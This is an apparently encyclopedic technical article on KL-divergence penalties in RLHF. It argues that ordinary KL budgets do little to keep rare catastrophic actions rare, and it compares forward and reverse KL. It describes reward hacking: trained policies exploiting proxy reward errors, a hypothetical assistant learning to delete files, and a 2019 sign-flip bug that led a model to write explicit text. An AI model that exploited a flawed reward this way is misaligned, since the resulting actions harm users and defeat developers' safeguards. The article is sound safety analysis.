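# Divergence penalties that keep a trained policy near its base model, and their effect on rare catastrophic actions

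## What a penalty for leaving the base model is meant to do

Developers add a divergence penalty to an AI system's training objective to keep the system's behaviour close to that of an earlier, more familiar version. The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare outputs from a language model, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which output they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The scores contain errors, and training on the score alone tends to exploit them. The penalty limits this by counting every departure from the earlier version against the language model. Developers usually measure the departure by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is appealing partly for safety, because it should keep training from turning a very rare and very harmful action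 into a common one.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to free some disk space. The assistant can move old files to an archive, ask which files matter, or delete files. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. (A language model is also a policy, and its actions are pieces of text.) At first, the assistant archives with probability 0.9, asks with probability 0.099, and deletes with probability 0.001. This starting policy, which stays fixed, is the *base policy*, or base model.

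The developers now train the assistant on a score for the space freed, which gives 1 for archiving, 0 for asking and 3 for deleting. That score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy visits, but the correlation breaks down under optimisation. Here the base policy deletes files once in a thousand requests, so testers who watched it could easily mistake the score for a sound one.

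The *trusted policy* is behaviour that people believe is safe, perhaps that of the human technicians whose work the base model learned to imitate. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. A base model may be only an approximation of the trusted policy, and most of the paper is about how that difference can make the penalty fail.

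### The objective and the KL term

Training with the penalty looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{trained}}[r(a)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{base}).$$

The first term is the average proxy reward over the actions the trained policy takes. The second is the divergence from the base policy, multiplied by a penalty coefficient β. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the typical RLHF objective; the base model there is often one that developers have already fine-tuned on example responses. The divergence itself is

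$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_a \text{trained}(a)\,\ln\frac{\text{trained}(a)}{\text{base}(a)}.$$

For each action, divide the trained policy's probability by the base policy's. This is the *probability ratio*. Take its natural logarithm, weight it by how often the trained policy takes the action, and add up. The unit is the nat. Suppose training has raised deletion from 0.001 to 0.1, mostly at the expense of archiving:

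| Action | Base | Trained | Ratio | Log of ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.89 | −0.118 | −0.094 |
| Ask | 0.099 | 0.100 | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Delete | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 | 4.605 | 0.461 |

The total is 0.37 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two policies give every action the same probability. The deletion term alone is larger than the total, although the trained policy deletes only one time in ten.

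The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the trained policy first, as here, it is the *reverse KL*, which averages over what the trained policy does. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes its effect as a large penalty wherever the new model puts substantial probability on outputs to which the base model gave low probability. Developers can estimate it easily by sampling text from the model in training, computing the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) under both models, and subtracting. The penalty applies to every token, while the reward usually comes once, at the end of the text.

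### What the best policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{base}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Write both terms of the objective as a single average under the trained policy, and it becomes −β times the average of ln[trained(a) / (base(a) e^{r(a)/β})]. Dividing the denominator by Z turns it into π\*, so the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(trained || π\*). The first part does not depend on the trained policy. The second is at its best, zero, exactly when the trained policy is π\*.

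So each action keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the disk-space example:

| β | Archive | Ask | Delete | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 93.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 23.2% | 0.05% | 76.8% | 4.78 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.91 |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 leaves the assistant still mostly archiving files, but at 0.25 it deletes them three times out of four.

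Training aims at these policies but may stop short of them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used the same formula to estimate the best reward attainable at each level of KL in a test with a known reward function. After two million sampled continuations, the trained policies still scored well below that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap.

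A penalty with coefficient β subtracts β from the reward for each nat of divergence, so the policy will still move far from the base model if the reward is high enough. A *KL budget* instead caps the total divergence. If the reward is known in advance and training finds the true optimum, the two are mostly interchangeable, since for any cap that actually binds, some β gives the same policy. They differ in practice when the reward contains surprises. With β fixed at 0.5, raising the mistaken reward for deletion from 3 to 6 increases the best policy's deletion rate from 5.6% to 96%. Under a budget of 0.23 nats, the deletion rate could not exceed about 7%, whatever the reward.

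Cohen and colleagues ran into this when they trained a language model to play a teacher whose reward was the positive sentiment of a student's replies. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the fixed penalty was "swamped and ignored". When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the agent learned nothing useful. They eventually built a policy whose divergence from the base model could not exceed a set budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

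Ziegler and colleagues had earlier chosen something between a fixed penalty and a hard limit. Their runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they picked a target divergence and let a controller adjust β to reach it. The target was 6 nats for vividly descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing. When the policy drifted past the target, the controller raised β by at most 2% per update, which discouraged further drift but did not prevent it.

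### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for the best policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior probability is the prior probability times the strength of the evidence, normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats training as a way of approximating the posterior, with the base model as the prior and e^{r/β} as the evidence supplied by the reward. The mathematics was already known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which reproves the equivalence for agents that act over many steps, traces it to an older literature that treats control as a kind of inference.

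Korbak and colleagues argue that the objective needs the penalty because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or shares it among several that tie. Better exploration would not prevent this, and neither would a better reward, even one that captured human preferences perfectly. They also note that some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the divergence term degenerates. They conclude that the divergence explains RLHF's success.

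For the file-deleting assistant, the Bayesian reading is mainly useful for showing how the protection fails. The prior odds are 900 to 1 in favour of archiving over deleting. The reward for deletion is higher by 2, which multiplies the odds of deletion by e^{2/β}. At β = 0.5 that is a factor of about 55, and the odds are still 16 to 1 for archiving. At β = 0.25 it is nearly 3,000, and deletion becomes more likely than archiving. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies the Bayesian reading to safety, makes the same point in general terms. A strong penalty means a modest update, while a weak one amounts to taking the evidence as close to absolute truth. But Bayes' rule offers no protection against wrong evidence, and the evidence here is a proxy reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are always proxies and that language models can exploit their mistakes.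 In their scheme, such a mistake is an error in specifying the target distribution, and a training algorithm that approximates the target perfectly will reproduce it.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Ziegler, was unconvinced for a different reason. He thought a system should often end up with no randomness, since the best action is not a random one. If developers want varied outputs, they should reward variety. He considered staying close to the original distribution of web text more of a hack than a principle. One person replied that his approach relies on people eventually being able to specify, or give feedback on, what they really care about. Anyone who doubts that will want to stay near existing data, because that limits how far training can exploit bad feedback.

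The two sides disagree less about harmful actions than about the general philosophy. Christiano mainly used the penalty to keep the policy exploring and to stop it from changing faster than the reward model could adapt. The second use also protects against a faulty reward.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that had learned to generate melodies and molecules from data, using a frozen copy of the original network to supply the base probabilities. The researchers were already motivated by distrust of the reward, and noted that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*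 (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, July 2019) applied the method to chatbots that learned from recorded conversations with people.

Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the penalty to GPT-2 and to rewards learned from human comparisons two months later. They gave three reasons for using it. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their writing tasks, it was also part of the task definition, since the human labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Samples from a model trained without it were strings of repeated adverbs and exclamation marks. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) kept the first two reasons and tested a range of values of β. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively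 correlated with human preferences.

Nobody in this early work was worrying much about catastrophe, and a 2019 accident at OpenAI shows how preventing it differs from keeping text fluent. A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues remark that a flipped reward would usually have produced gibberish, but here training still held the model near natural language while it optimised for negative sentiment. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The penalty kept the prose fluent but did not keep a rare kind of content rare, at least against a reward that was as wrong as it could be.

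The penalty then became routine. In a paper that appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularised. That is no longer true. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave the penalty out, although most RLHF in the strict sense still includes it.

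### The claim

In the introduction to their paper, Cohen and colleagues briefly argue that KL divergence from the base policy enforces closeness in a robust, "safety-conscious" way. If the base policy gives an action a very low probability and the trained policy does not, the KL penalty is high, even though L_p norms can be small. They conclude that if the base policy is very unlikely to cause some disaster, a policy trained under the penalty is also very unlikely to cause it.

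An L_p distance depends on the differences between probabilities and ignores their ratios. To compute it, one raises the size of each difference to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. In the disk-space example, moving a tenth of the probability from archiving to deletion, as in the first table, gives a KL of 0.37 nats. If training had instead moved that tenth from archiving to asking and left deletion at 0.001, the KL would be 0.045 nats, about an eighth as much. The L_1 distance is 0.2 and the L_2 distance is 0.14 in both cases, so by either measure an assistant that has started deleting files is no further from the base model than one that asks more questions.

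So the comparative half of the claim has some merit. The other half, that unlikely outcomes remain very unlikely, is quantitative. Cohen and colleagues note that the protection is absolute when the base policy gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, because any positive probability under the trained policy then makes the KL infinite, which exceeds any finite budget. Language models, however, give practically every string of text some probability above zero. For the assistant, even a policy that always deletes has a KL of only 6.91 nats from the base model.

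## How far a KL budget limits a rare action

The 6.91 nats is the natural logarithm of 1,000, because the base model deletes files once in 1,000 requests. In general, a policy that always takes an action of base probability p has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the base model, which is 13.8 nats for one in a million and 20.7 nats for one in a billion. But a catastrophe need not be certain to matter, and we can calculate exactly how often a policy could cause one on a smaller budget. To give the claim its best case, we assume that the base model is the trusted policy itself rather than an imitation of it.

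### The two-outcome bound

Sort everything the policy could do into two groups, catastrophic and harmless. The items may be single actions, whole conversations or long courses of conduct, as long as the KL covers the same items. Let p be the total probability of the catastrophic group under the base policy, and d its total probability under the trained policy. The divergence then splits into four parts:

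$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) = d\ln\frac{d}{p} + (1-d)\ln\frac{1-d}{1-p} + d\,K_{\text{cat}} + (1-d)\,K_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here K_cat measures how differently the two policies behave when they cause a catastrophe, and K_rest measures how differently they behave when they don't. The formula comes from writing the trained probability of each catastrophic action as d times its share of the group's probability under the trained policy, and the base probability as p times its share under the base policy. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is then ln(d/p) plus the logarithm of the ratio of the shares. Summing over the group, weighted by the trained policy's probabilities, gives d ln(d/p) from the first term and d K_cat from the second. The same steps give the terms for the harmless group.

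K_cat and K_rest are themselves KL divergences, so neither can be negative, and dropping them leaves a lower limit on the cost:

$$d\ln\frac{d}{p} + (1-d)\ln\frac{1-d}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which says that grouping outcomes together never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, call the inequality folklore and prove it for a family of divergences. The order of the two policies in the KL matters, because forward KL, which averages over the base policy's actions, limits d much less.

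A policy meets the limit exactly if it keeps the base policy's proportions within each group, multiplying the probability of every catastrophic action by d/p and of every harmless one by (1−d)/(1−p). In the disk-space example, raising the probability of deletion from 0.001 to 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.3666 nats. The trained policy in the first table has a divergence of 0.3673 nats, slightly more than the minimum, because it took the extra probability from archiving alone. When d = 1, the policy with the smallest divergence is the base policy conditioned on catastrophe, and *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) gives the divergence of such a conditioned policy as exactly ln(1/p).

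Some policy always reaches the limit, so p and the KL alone cannot give a stronger guarantee. A stronger one requires further facts about the reward or about how training works.

### What ordinary budgets allow

Fixing the budget and solving for d gives the highest probability that a policy can assign to the catastrophe:

| Probability under the base policy | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | 20 nats |
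|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 74% |
| Exactly zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two right-hand columns correspond to the budgets Cohen and colleagues used for whole conversations in their teacher experiment. Ziegler and colleagues' targets of 6 and 10 nats were of the same order. At 10 nats, a policy can do in every conversation anything that the base model does in one conversation out of 22,026, since e^10 ≈ 22,026. Cohen and colleagues use the same conversion to interpret their results.

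Even the rates in the left-hand column are worrying for a widely used assistant. If the base model handles a million requests a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each, it causes about one disaster a day. A trained policy that diverges from it by 0.1 nats per request could cause up to almost 12,000 a day.

Developers usually know only an average KL over many prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the bound still holds when p and d are also averaged over those prompts. But the KL may be concentrated on a few prompts. A mean of 0.1 nats could be 10 nats on one request in a hundred and zero on the rest, where the assistant would behave exactly like its base model. On that one kind of request, an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model could reach 76%.

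People sometimes make a quick estimate with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses it to relate a model's average KL to its rate of unsafe outputs. The inequality is far too loose for rare events. It allows a rise of 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats and 71 at 1 nat, however unlikely the event was under the base model, and at 10 nats it rules out nothing. The paper also notes that the bound applies only to the prompts used to measure the KL. Its small KL values came from training prompts with a safety guardrail in the context, so they put no limit on the unsafe rate in plain chat.

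### Why rarity helps so little

Reading down a column of the table, each step makes the catastrophe a thousand times rarer under the base policy, and the ceiling falls by less than half after the first step. When p is small, the minimum cost is very nearly

$$d\ln\frac{1}{p} - h(d), \qquad h(d) = -d\ln d-(1-d)\ln(1-d).$$

The term h(d) is at most ln 2, about 0.69, and does not depend on p. The base probability p matters only through d ln(1/p), where d is the fraction of cases in which the policy causes the catastrophe. Dividing p by 1,000 adds 6.9 to ln(1/p), which is then multiplied by d. At d = 10%, this raises the required KL divergence by only 0.69 nats.

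Two approximations make the table easy to reproduce. For large budgets, Gerchinovitz and colleagues give d ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p), which for a one-in-a-million event and 10 nats yields 77% against the exact 76%. At 0.1 nats the same formula yields 5.7% against the exact 1.2%. A better bound for small budgets is KL ≥ d(ln(d/p) − 1), from *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026), which also yields 1.2%. With either formula, squaring p roughly halves the ceiling. At 10 nats, going from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the ceiling from 76% to 39%.

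One can also run the calculation backwards, and ask how rare the catastrophe must be under the base policy for a given budget to hold it at a chosen level. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) has the formula, though for another purpose: p can be no larger than about exp(−(KL + h(d))/d). To hold a catastrophe at 1%:

| Budget | Base probability required |
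|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | about 1 in 6 million |
| 1 nat | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 10 nats | about 10⁻⁴³⁷ |

Operations researchers do something similar when they plan for the worst distribution within a given KL divergence of their estimate. According to the 2019 review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, they can keep the original estimate and impose a stricter risk level on it. An AI developer usually can't confirm by testing that a model meets the stricter level. A million test runs in which the action never occurs show that its probability is below a few in a million, but no feasible number of runs could show that it is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

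A single text can be extremely improbable under the base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chat model Llama 2. Yet a policy that wrote this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama 2 would have a KL divergence from it of only 13.35 nats. A catastrophe can also usually happen through many different strings. For example, many commands can delete files, and each can appear with many different wordings around it. The base model's probability of the catastrophe, p, is the sum over all these strings, so it can be substantial even if each string's probability is negligible.

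If an action has a base probability of exactly zero, giving it any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite. A penalty with any positive coefficient therefore rules it out as firmly as a budget does, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes. For an action with a positive base probability p, the ceiling on its trained probability falls smoothly to zero as p does, but very slowly. Under a budget of 1 nat, the ceiling reaches 0.1% only when p is around 10⁻⁴³⁸. In practice, a budget therefore protects much better against impossible actions than against merely rare ones. Deleting files is impossible for an assistant without permission to delete them, but only rare for one that has learned not to.

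### The same action under a fixed penalty

With a penalty instead of a budget, the result depends on the reward. Suppose every catastrophic action scores Δ more than every harmless one. At the optimum, as in the file-deleting example, that advantage multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the best policy takes the catastrophic action at these rates:

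| Reward advantage Δ | Base probability 1 in a million | Base probability 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015% | 0.000015% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.0022% |
| 1.38 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 33% |
| 3 | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

With β = 0.1, an action that the base model takes with probability p reaches even odds when its reward advantage is β ln(1/p). For a one-in-a-million action, that advantage is 1.38. The KL divergence is then 6.2 nats, so the penalty is 0.62, while the expected reward rises by 0.69. For a one-in-a-billion action, the required advantage is 2.07. Each further factor of 1,000 in rarity raises it by another 0.69, which a slightly larger error in the reward can offset.

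A reward error of 1.38 is not large if ordinary answers differ by several points. The error also doesn't have to cover every catastrophic action. If the reward model overrates only one in a thousand of the ways to cause the disaster, and the rest earn nothing extra, the relevant base probability is one in a billion instead of one in a million, and an advantage of 2.07 is enough.

Short of the threshold, however, a fixed penalty keeps rare actions rare. In the row for Δ = 1, making the action a thousand times rarer under the base policy makes it a thousand times rarer after training. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy can raise no action's probability by more than a factor of e^10, about 22,000, so a one-in-a-trillion action stays below one in 40 million. A budget gives no such protection, because its corresponding β is not fixed. If no other change to the policy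 would raise reward more for the same divergence, the effective β falls until the budget is used up.

This proportional protection is guaranteed only at the exact optimum, and a policy that falls short of the optimum can cause the catastrophe more often. Suppose the base model causes a catastrophe one time in a million, the catastrophe scores 1 while everything else scores 0, and β is again 0.1. The best policy causes the catastrophe 2.2% of the time, but a policy that causes it 5.8% of the time scores as well as the base model on the penalised objective. The protection also depends on a known limit to the reward.

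### From probability to expected harm

So far a catastrophe has been a single event, with no account of its size. Let H be the harm that an action causes. The expected harm under the trained policy obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{trained}}[H] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{base}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\lambda H}\big]\Big)$$

for every positive number λ. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, after a variational formula from the 1970s, and it follows from the same algebra that produced the best policy for a penalised reward. Put λH in place of the reward and set β to 1. No policy can then score more than ln E_base[e^{λH}] on the penalised objective, and rearranging that fact gives the inequality. In effect the formula asks what a policy would do if its trainers rewarded harm, and charges every other policy at that rate.

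Each λ gives a valid bound, and the best choice depends on the budget. A large λ shrinks the KL term but increases the exponential average, where the worst outcomes dominate. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey with the same title as the 2019 review, shows that the smallest bound over all λ equals the worst expected harm that any policy within the budget could cause. If a catastrophe always does the same amount of harm and every other outcome does none, this worst expected harm is that amount times the percentage in the table of budgets.

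The reassurance this bound offers depends on how harm varies under the base policy. If harm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), according to the survey's formula. That is 1.4 standard deviations for 1 nat and 4.5 for 10 nats, which a developer might well accept for harms such as slow or clumsy answers.

When two catastrophes add the same expected harm under the base policy, a KL budget allows more expected harm from the rarer, more severe one. Suppose one catastrophe causes a million units of harm and has a base probability of one in a million, while another causes a billion units and has a base probability of one in a billion. Each adds one unit of expected harm under the base policy. With a budget of 1 nat, expected harm can reach about 95,000 units for the first and 59 million for the second. The ceiling is higher for the second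 because its harm is a thousand times greater, while the maximum probability allowed by the budget falls only from about 9.5% to 5.9%.

The bound therefore holds only if the average of e^{λH} under the base policy is finite, a condition that *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states with the general formula. For the average to be finite for some λ, larger harms must become rarer at least exponentially fast. If the probability of a harm greater than x falls only as 1/x², harms above a million units have a base probability of one in a trillion. Raising that to one in 10,000 takes 0.0017 nats and, since harms in that range average two million units, adds about 200 units of expected harm. Adding the same 200 units through harms above a billion units takes only 0.0000024 nats. Still larger harms make the required divergence arbitrarily small, so no positive budget limits expected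 harm. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution (one whose extremes become rare more slowly than exponentially). Their main concern is heavy-tailed reward, where no positive budget limits the expected reward.

Real harm has a maximum, so its exponential average is always finite. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-outcome bound then applies directly to average harm, measured as a fraction of the maximum. But the maximum can be so large that the bound still allows great average harm. If the worst outcome is the death of all eight billion people, and the base policy causes it with a probability of one in a trillion, the expected toll under the base policy is less than a hundredth of one death. A budget of 0.1 nats allows the trained policy an expected toll of about 38 million.

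### Do unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely?

Cohen and colleagues are right about impossible outcomes, but a KL limit of ordinary size does not keep merely rare outcomes "very unlikely" in any sense that a safety engineer would accept. Their argument rests on the log-ratio, which is indeed high, at 11.5 for a rise from one in a million to 10%. But the KL divergence weights that log-ratio by the new probability of 10%, and the total, including the contribution from all other outcomes, is only about 1.06 nats.

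A small enough KL budget would keep a rare action rare. To hold a one-in-a-million action to one in 100,000, the budget can be no more than about 0.000014 nats. Within that budget, training could move an evenly balanced choice between two harmless answers only from 50% to 50.26%. Moving it from 50% to 90%, a fairly modest change, takes 0.37 nats, and a budget that size would also let the policy take the one-in-a-million action almost 4% of the time. A single limit on total divergence therefore cannot allow much useful training while ruling out a large increase in rare catastrophic actions.

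The ceilings describe the worst policy within the budget, and nothing pushes training towards that policy unless the reward favours the catastrophe. Making an action universal also takes ln(1/p) nats, so rarer actions use more of the budget. A harmless habit with a base probability of 1% takes 4.6 nats, while a one-in-a-million disaster takes 13.8, so if both earn the same reward the penalty steers the policy towards the habit. A fixed penalty also keeps rare actions rare in proportion to their base probability, provided that training reaches the optimum and the reward's errors are small compared with β ln(1/p). These are reasons to expect a tolerable outcome when the reward is roughly right. But the penalty was supposed to help when the reward is badly wrong, and in that case the ceilings are the relevant figures.

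Mathematicians met the same weakness when studying errors in probabilistic models. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, studied how far an event's probability could be off if the model was slightly wrong. They found the Donsker–Varadhan relation tight for ordinary probabilities but "not useful" for rare events, where an error matters in proportion to the probability itself. An error of one percentage point is negligible for an event that happens half the time, but it is 10,000 times the probability of a one-in-a-million event. They turned to Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and has other members that can weigh large probability ratios more heavily. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) likewise found the resulting limits tighter once an event is rare enough.

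## Why the direction of the divergence matters

Under reverse KL, the rarer an action was under the base policy, the more it costs to make it common, although the cost rises only with the logarithm. Forward KL lacks even this property. It puts the base policy first,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{trained}) = \sum_a \text{base}(a)\,\ln\frac{\text{base}(a)}{\text{trained}(a)},$$

and so averages over what the base policy does. Grouping actions into catastrophic and harmless, as in the two-outcome bound, gives the minimum forward KL for raising a catastrophe from probability p to d:

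$$p\ln\frac{p}{d} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-d} \;\approx\; -\ln(1-d) \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small.}$$

The base probability has dropped out. Raising an action to 50% costs about 0.69 nats, however rare it was:

| Base probability | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.67 | 0.69 |
| Exactly zero | infinite | 0.69 |

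A forward-KL limit of 0.1 nats lets a policy take an action up to 9.5% of the time even if the base model never takes it, and a limit of 1 nat allows up to 63%.

### Why new actions cost so little

Forward KL weights each action by its base probability, so an action that the base model never takes has zero weight, however likely the trained policy makes it. The penalty comes entirely from the probability that ordinary actions lose. If the disk-space assistant replaces archiving files with a new action half the time, the forward KL is about the same whether the new action is deleting the files or telling a joke.

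*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of a limit on forward KL that holds for any new behaviour. Suppose the trained policy does something new with probability d and otherwise acts like the base policy. Every response then keeps at least a fraction 1−d of its base probability, so the log-ratio of base to trained probability never exceeds −ln(1−d). Forward KL is an average of these log-ratios, so it cannot exceed that limit either. In the paper's example, 5% of the probability in a normal distribution moves to a new peak six standard deviations away. The forward KL is 0.05 nats and the reverse KL is 0.70. A harmless shift of the whole distribution by half a standard deviation would add about 0.125 nats in either direction, enough to hide the new peak from anyone monitoring forward KL.

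They also measured both directions in small Qwen3 language models, each trained on a single reward. On mathematics problems, they rewarded one version of the 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers and another for short ones, which could be bare guesses. The forward KL per token was 0.68 for the first and 0.15 for the second, so by this measure the model trained only for brevity had stayed closer to the base. The reverse KL per token gave the opposite order, at 1.01 and 4.18. Some of that gap comes from counting per token. If the short answers were about nine tokens long and the correct solutions about 300, as in the main experiments, the reverse KL of a whole answer was higher for the model trained on correctness. In programming tasks, forward KL did distinguish the models that gamed their reward, though less sharply than reverse KL.

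A fixed forward-KL penalty is weak against rare catastrophes for the same reason. At the optimum, r(a) + β·base(a)/trained(a) must equal the same number λ for every action the policy takes, since otherwise moving a little probability from one action to another would improve the objective. Hence

$$\text{trained}(a) = \frac{\beta\,\text{base}(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}.$$

Suppose a catastrophic action is very rare under the base model and scores Δ more than every other action. With a forward KL penalty of weight β, where β is less than Δ, the best policy takes that action with probability of about 1 − β/Δ. For β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, that is 80%. With the same values and a reverse KL penalty, an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model has a probability of only 0.015% under the best policy.

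Some researchers choose forward KL because it allows new behaviour. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, used it to let models find solutions outside the base model's range. They estimate the penalty from the trained model's own responses. As a response's base probability tends to zero, its penalty tends to 1, whereas the log-ratio in reverse KL would grow without limit. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that its base model had failed to solve. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model trained with their method solved 35% of the 2024 problems and 48% of the 2025 ones, against 25% and 17% with reverse KL. Their method also flattens the base distribution where rewards are low. Without that step, the model solved 20% and 22%, so forward KL alone did worse than reverse KL on the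 2024 problems and better on the 2025 ones. Forward KL would also leave a model freer to take a harmful action that the reward model overrated.

Imitation learning can also produce a base model that gives some probability to actions the demonstrators never take. As Cohen and colleagues note, it can only be relied on to make KL(trusted || base) small, and giving such an action a 1% probability adds only about 0.01 nats to that divergence.

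### Losing a safe response

When a policy drops a behaviour, forward KL rather than reverse KL gives the larger penalty. If the policy stops producing a response that had probability s under the base model, the reverse KL is −ln(1−s) and the forward KL is infinite.

Suppose that when a user asks the base assistant to empty a folder, it warns 5% of the time that the folder holds the only copy of something, and otherwise empties it. The proxy reward is 1 lower for a warning because a warning delays the task. With β = 0.1, the best policy under reverse KL warns about once in 420,000 requests. Losing the warning adds 0.051 nats of divergence, a penalty of 0.005, while the average reward rises by 0.05. The resulting harm requires no new action, because the assistant was already emptying folders 95% of the time. Under forward KL with the same β, the best policy still warns about once in 220 requests.

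Under forward KL, the best policy gives every action at least a fraction β/(β+R) of its base probability, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, because λ in the policy's formula can be at most β above the highest reward. Here that fraction is one eleventh. Reverse KL with a fixed β instead prevents any action's probability from rising by more than a factor of e^{R/β}, but it lets a low-scoring action's probability shrink exponentially.

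A forward-KL budget protects rare safe responses much less than common ones, because it weights each response's drop in log-probability by its probability under the base model. With a budget of 0.1 nats, a policy can reduce a response from 10% to 1.7%, or one from 1% to about one in six million. A forward-KL budget therefore does about as little to preserve a warning that the base model seldom gives as a reverse-KL budget does to prevent a rare disaster from becoming more common.

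Direction matters less for a refusal that the base model gives almost every time. If the base model refuses a dangerous request with probability 99% and training cuts this to 1%, the divergence on that request is 4.5 nats in either direction, because a common response has become rare and a rare one has become common. Reverse KL is least protective of safe responses that the base model gives only occasionally, such as a warning or a clarifying question, when the alternative is something the base model already does often.

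Forward KL preserves the base model's harmful actions along with its useful ones. If the reward correctly scores deletion below everything else, training under reverse KL can make deletion exponentially rarer, while forward KL keeps it at no less than β/(β+R) of its rate in the base model. *SAGE* (2026) similarly objects that forward KL covers all of the base model's outputs, including those that earn no reward.

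A developer can measure both directions, whichever one the training uses. Li, Woo and colleagues recommend forward KL for detecting forgetting and reverse KL for detecting invention. In their example, a policy that keeps only one of two equally likely groups of responses has a forward KL of 8.31 nats and a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forward KL, measured on the new task alone, explained 96% of the variance in how much the models forgot about earlier tasks.

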